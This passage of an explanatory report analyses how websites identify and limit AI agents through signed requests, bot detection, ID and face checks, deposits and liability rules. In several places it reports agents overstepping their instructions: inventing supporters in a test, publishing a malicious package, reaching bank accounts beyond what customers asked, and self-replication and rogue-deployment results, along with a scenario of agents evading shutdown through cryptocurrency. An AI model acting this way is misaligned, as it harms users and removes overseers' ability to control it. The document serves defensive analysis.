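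Users and agent makers reply that the person is the visitor and the agent is just their way of using the site. In court, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Shops don't normally choose their customers' browsers. Educated Guesswork explains that an agent built into a browser clicks the same links and buttons as its user, so it works whether or not the site's operator wants it to. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the Ninth Circuit to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

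Agent developers also have reason to worry about how sites would use an agent's identity. Amazon has its own AI agents, and Perplexity says the lawsuit is an attempt to suppress a competitor that undermines Amazon's advertising. If Comet identified itself, Amazon could block it and allow only its own agent to work in its store.

Agent makers mostly object to sites refusing their agents, and a site could learn that a visitor is an agent without having the right to refuse it for that reason alone. Treating an agent as its user would also mean applying the user's limits to it, so if the limit were four tickets, a fan with ten assistants could still buy only four. To enforce that, the seller would have to know which assistants belonged to the same fan, which takes more identification than Comet's maker was willing to give.

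### Making honesty worth more

Cloudflare's newest policy rewards declared agents in some places and blocks them in others. In *Your site, your rules* (July 2026), Lee and Becker promised that honesty would earn an operator "more access, not less". The same announcement said that, from September 15, websites new to Cloudflare would block agents on pages with ads unless their owners change the setting. Cloudflare used to let in bots on its verified list by default, but now the site must also allow the bot's category.

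On a page with ads, a declared agent therefore faces the same choice as at the ticket seller that blocks them all. The difference is that Cloudflare can punish hiding on one site by withdrawing trusted status on all the others it protects, which it puts at more than 20% of web domains. Suppose that an operator's visits to those sites are all equally valuable and that 5% of them are to pages that block declared agents. If it hides on those pages, it keeps 100% of its visits unless Cloudflare catches it, in which case it loses them all for as long as it would otherwise have benefited:

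hiding pays if (1 − chance of being caught) × 100% > 95%

Hiding is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 5%. If sites blocked 40% of the operator's visits, hiding would be worthwhile at any chance below 40%. The threat of being caught therefore weakens as more sites block declared agents. It also works only if the operator has a reputation to protect.

Other proposals try to give agents better access if they identify themselves. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) would replace robots.txt with a file called agents.txt that sets terms for each type of agent. In its example, a personal agent can read a fixed amount per day without logging in, while a subscriber's agent has no limit. The site would rely on each agent's description of itself, so an AI company's crawler could get a personal agent's access by claiming to be one, unless the site had another way to check.

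*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) suggests directing agents to a separate part of the site, where they could show their credentials and make requests without clicking through pages designed for people. That could save both sides time and computing power, but only if it serves agents at least as well as the ordinary pages would. If the ticket seller offered agents only its most expensive seats, an assistant looking for the best price would have a reason to return to the ordinary pages and pose as a fan.

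## Which defences hold as agents become more capable?

A site can ask a visitor to show an ability, look like a person, give up something scarce, or name somebody who is accountable for the visitor. Better AI directly weakens the first two as evidence that a visitor is human. An agent doesn't acquire a SIM card or a legal identity just by becoming more capable, but it may get better at earning, renting or stealing one.

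### Ability and appearance

Tests of ability fail first, because they have to stay easy enough for nearly everyone while agents keep improving. Some puzzles still stop some agents, mainly because the agents click imprecisely or respond too slowly, but developers have plenty of other reasons to fix both problems. A site should no longer treat a correct answer as evidence that the visitor is a person.

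Tests of appearance can stay effective for longer, because a detector can combine many traits and keep some of them secret. But the models that Rmus and colleagues trained against a detector passed it far more often, and a capable agent could probably do much of that trial and error itself. Running an agent in a real person's browser and account takes no special capability, and then only the agent's behaviour might give it away. Behaviour will also become less useful for detection as more customers let assistants do part of their shopping, because ordinary accounts will then mix human and automated activity.

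### What agents can earn, rent or steal

A phone number costs the same whether a person or an agent buys it, so a price can still work as a defence after agents have learned to solve the puzzles meant to stop them. In the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 never managed to get a phone number, although it eventually found an email service that didn't ask for one.

AISI's RepliBench tests skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, including passing banks' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running.

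AISI judged at the time that models were unlikely to manage this outside the laboratory, partly because they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. Suppose that an agent has to get hold of a model's weights, obtain computing power, install the copy and keep it running, with a 60% chance of success at each stage:

chance of completing all four = 0.6⁴ ≈ 13%

At 90% per stage, the chance of completing the whole sequence would be 66%. Moderate gains on single tasks can therefore produce a sudden gain on the whole sequence. The tests are also simpler than the real tasks, and AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in practice.

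Those results are out of date because much more capable models have appeared since. Newer tests have looked at the theft of computing power. In May 2026, the research group Palisade Research reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other computers and started working copies of itself there in 81% of attempts, according to a summary on corsummit.netlify.app. Wizwand's *Autonomous replication on target-1 (citrusdrop) API model runs* (2026) lists what appear to be runs from the same test, with a rate of 6% for Claude Opus 4, which came out nine months earlier. The test machines had known types of weakness, so a well-defended company should be a harder target. But an agent that can steal computing power doesn't have to pay for it or pass a cloud company's identity check.

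Deposits weaken for a different reason. Like the earlier charges for new identities, they have to rise as detection gets worse. Suppose that the ticket reseller makes $80 from each account that succeeds, and that the ticket seller cancels the orders and keeps the deposit of every account it catches. If it catches a share p of them, reselling loses money when

deposit > $80 × (1 − p) ÷ p

If the seller catches half the accounts, a deposit of just over $80 is enough. If better disguises cut that share to 10%, the deposit has to exceed $720, which few fans would put down for a concert. Requiring a scarce resource can therefore stop being a deterrent even though agents are no better at obtaining it.

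### Identity checks that rely on pictures

An accountable principal is the kind of evidence that depends least on what agents can do. It fails if the principal doesn't exist, can't be reached, or has nothing to lose. AI most directly affects checks that the principal exists, because many companies now do them remotely, using a photograph of a document and a video of a face. These checks are meant to establish who is answerable, but they too test appearance.

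The documents are the weaker half. In *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026) used generative AI to help make 140 fake identity cards. They tested nine publicly available detectors and AI models on 560 photographs of the fakes and 136 of genuine documents. At their default settings, the nine accepted between 24% and 37% of the fakes. When made strict enough to accept only 1% of the fakes, every one rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents.

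None of these was a complete identity-checking service, but commercial products have also done badly. The US Department of Homeland Security tested several in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fakes.

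Face checks did better in the same programme. The best of 18 systems for spotting fake faces let no attacks through, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Services in everyday use can be much weaker than the best product in a trial. In *X-rated Compliance Theater*, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) tested the age checks that adult websites use in four European countries. All ten services that estimated a visitor's age from a selfie accepted some kind of synthetic or altered face within three attempts. Eight accepted a real-time face swap.

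Lavermicocca and colleagues also sent obviously fake driving licences to eight services that check documents, and four accepted them. Neither of the two services that compared the document's photograph with a selfie accepted them. An age check only has to establish that a visitor is an adult, so a bank's checks may well be stricter.

Generative AI may not yet be responsible for much of the trade in false documents. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) found that underground sellers appear to rely mainly on templates and ordinary image editing. Their prices are already low. Das and colleagues report that a site called OnlyFake charged about $15 for a document. If a service accepted 13.8% of such documents, checked nothing else, and required a new one for each attempt, then

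cost per accepted identity = $15 ÷ 0.138 ≈ $109

This figure is rough, because OnlyFake's documents may have been better or worse than those in the US test. But it is nearly eight times the $14 that the reseller in the earlier example paid to rent a real person's credential. Better document checks would raise the cost of faking a person but not of hiring one, so past a certain point they would do more to push the reseller towards renting credentials than to reduce the number of identities it can get.

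The chip in a passport is stronger evidence than a picture of the passport. It lets a reader verify the document cryptographically, so a more realistic image doesn't help a forger. However, many remote checks can't read chips, and attackers can sometimes relay the responses of a genuine chip held elsewhere.

### Careless operators, criminals and disobedient agents

A defence that works well against one adversary may do nothing against another. A careless operator means no harm but gives an agent too much access or supervises it badly. A criminal operator deliberately uses agents to break the rules. The adversary can also be the agent itself, acting against its operator's wishes.

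| Defence | Careless operator | Criminal operator | Agent acting against its operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed requests | Work if the software signs by default | Can sign from a new domain, or not at all | Work only while the operator's systems control the connection |
| Bot detection | Catches many agents running as shipped | Weak against a well-made disguise | Depends on what disguise the agent can assemble |
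| Fees and deposits | Have little effect on one agent with too much access | Work if they cost more than the crime earns | Work if the agent can't get the money, but losing someone else's money may not deter it |
| Penalties for the principal | Encourage more care | Work if the authorities can find and reach the criminal | Encourage supervision, but don't deter the agent |
| Limits on each action | Reduce the damage | Reduce the profit | Reduce the damage |

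In autumn 2026, AI agents reached customers' accounts at major US banks, generally because the customers had given the agents their login details, according to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026). Some of the agents appeared to do more than the customers had asked. Stricter identity checks at sign-up would not have helped against these careless operators, since the accounts belonged to real customers.

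The chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab said in October that it was blocking Meta's agent, Muse, from moving clients' money, and asked "who's liable?" if something went wrong (McKay (2026), in *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents*). The law is unclear. The EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk but does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions, according to *AI Identity*. Harm from careless operators should still be the easiest of the three problems to reduce. These operators are identifiable, have money and usually don't want to hide, so they would respond to clear rules about liability.

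Criminals respond to profit and to the risk of arrest, but some work on agent governance leaves them out. For example, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* does not examine people who break rules they have agreed to follow. The OnlyFake case shows both the value and the limits of punishment. The site produced more than 10,000 false documents between about 2021 and 2024, and Romania extradited its creator to the United States in September 2025. He pleaded guilty in February 2026 and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million, according to *Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. A penalty of that size might well deter others, but it came years after the first sales and depended on another country's help.

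When an agent disobeys its operator, there is nobody to punish in the same way. The operator did not choose the act and may be one of its victims, as AISI was when an agent in its test invented supporters. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made the deployment hard to shut down, but METR expected doing so to become substantially easier within months.

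Penalties can still give the operator a reason to supervise its agents, provided it has enough to lose. Suppose that a disobedient agent would do $1 million of damage, that there is a one-in-1,000 chance of this each year, and that monitoring would halve the chance:

expected saving from monitoring = 0.0005 × $1,000,000 = $500 a year

If the monitoring costs $300 a year, an operator that has to pay for all the damage will buy it. An operator with only $400,000 can't lose more than that, so it would not buy the monitoring, which would save it only $200. Small operators of powerful agents may therefore need insurance, and Chan and colleagues mention insurers among the parties that could take on some responsibility for an agent's actions.

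Supervision no longer helps if the agent has left the operator's computers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an agent could earn cryptocurrency, rent servers with it and copy itself onto them. Shutting down one copy would then leave the rest running. Without a legal identity, the agent would have trouble using an ordinary bank, but some cloud and AI services already accept cryptocurrency. The analysis is conceptual and doesn't document a real case. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet doesn't make an agent independent, since whoever administers its servers can still shut them down. For such an agent, an identity check at the server company probably matters more than one at the ticket seller, because the server company can stop it.

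### Do defenders gain as much from better AI?

Defenders can also use better models to inspect documents, compare accounts and look for patterns that no human reviewer would have time to find. They can also design tests that are harder to fake. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, recorded 36 genuine video sessions and 72 in which software swapped the person's face in real time. A detector had an AUC of 0.878 on video of people sitting still and 0.988 on video of them making random movements, such as turning the head.

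The researchers had not retrained the detector. The higher figure combines its scores over several movements, which can expose flaws in a swapped face. The full system let through 2.8% of the attacks but also rejected 11.1% of the genuine sessions. Those percentages represent only two attacks and four genuine sessions, from just six people. Firc and colleagues also excluded any session that ran out of time.

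Attack and defence tend to improve together when both depend on the same skill, as with generating faces and recognising generated ones, though either side may be ahead for a few months.

In some areas, though, better AI mostly helps attackers. CAPTCHAs are one, since people don't improve along with the solvers. Attackers can also choose where to attack. Suppose that a reseller needs a verified identity from any one of ten services, and each has a 90% chance of resisting a new method:

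chance that all ten resist = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

The reseller therefore has a 65% chance of finding a way in, even though each service is fairly secure. AI also speeds up forgers more than it speeds up courts. Unlike attackers, defenders have to avoid harming honest people. At the rejection rate in the face-swap experiment, a bank with a million genuine applicants would turn away 111,000 of them.

Cryptography favours the defender even as agents improve, because a model that writes and draws more convincingly is no closer to forging a signature, as long as the mathematics behind the signature is sound. Attackers can still steal keys or persuade their owners to misuse them. Spending limits also keep working, because a bank's software can refuse a payment above $200 without identifying who or what requested it.

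### Five rules and their costs

The record of earlier defences supports five rules for anyone who lets agents in. Sites should begin by limiting what any new identity can do, and the limit has to cover newcomers as a group:

greatest possible loss = number of new identities × limit on each

If the ticket seller lets each new account order $200 of tickets on credit, one party with 1,000 accounts can owe it $200,000. The seller could instead limit all accounts less than a month old to a shared tenth of the tickets. This rule would disadvantage genuine first-time customers, because they would compete for fewer tickets, and a reseller might buy the whole allocation before they arrived.

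Sites can then give an account more privileges as it ages or in return for a deposit. Age is the weaker choice because an operator can age thousands of accounts at once, whereas deposits of $80 each on 1,000 accounts would tie up $80,000. But deposits exclude people without spare money. Any account that has earned privileges also becomes worth stealing or buying, so sites should check again when an account starts to behave like a different customer. These checks will sometimes inconvenience people who have only bought a new phone.

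When something goes wrong, the penalty should fall on the principal, because a banned agent can return within seconds under a new name, while a banned person has to find somebody else to stand in for them. This reduces privacy, since the site or an intermediary has to be able to recognise the same person again. Mistakes also do more harm, because someone whose assistant was hijacked could lose access for every agent they use. The rule therefore needs a quick way to appeal.

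Capping the damage from a single action is the most dependable of these measures, because it works against all three adversaries and doesn't require the site to know which one it faces. A bank can hold a large transfer for a day or ask the customer to confirm it on another device. Chan and colleagues also propose rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, and note that these are useful even if few others adopt them. The cap also has to cover the principal's daily total, or an agent can split one large payment into fifty small ones.

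Honest customers then have to wait, and sellers can't be sure that a sale is final. A buyer who regretted a purchase might falsely blame an agent to get it reversed. Some actions can't be undone at all. For example, outside systems had already installed Mythos 5's malicious package by the time PyPI removed it. A site should delay irreversible actions until somebody has checked them, even if it lets agents do almost everything else immediately.

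Sites should expect to replace every detector they use. Asking people to cover part of their face had exposed earlier face-swapping tools, but Firc and colleagues found that it made one current tool harder to detect than when people sat still, with the AUC falling from 0.910 to 0.840. They ran that tool with a setting that handles objects in front of the face, which may explain the result. A site that chose the test because of older research would not have known that it no longer helped against this tool.

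A site has to keep testing its detectors against current agents, including ones its own staff have disguised, to notice in time when a detector stops working. This testing is a permanent expense, and each replacement detector misjudges honest visitors in new ways. The site also needs a plan for the period between one detector failing and the next being ready, when limits on new identities and single actions may be its only protection.
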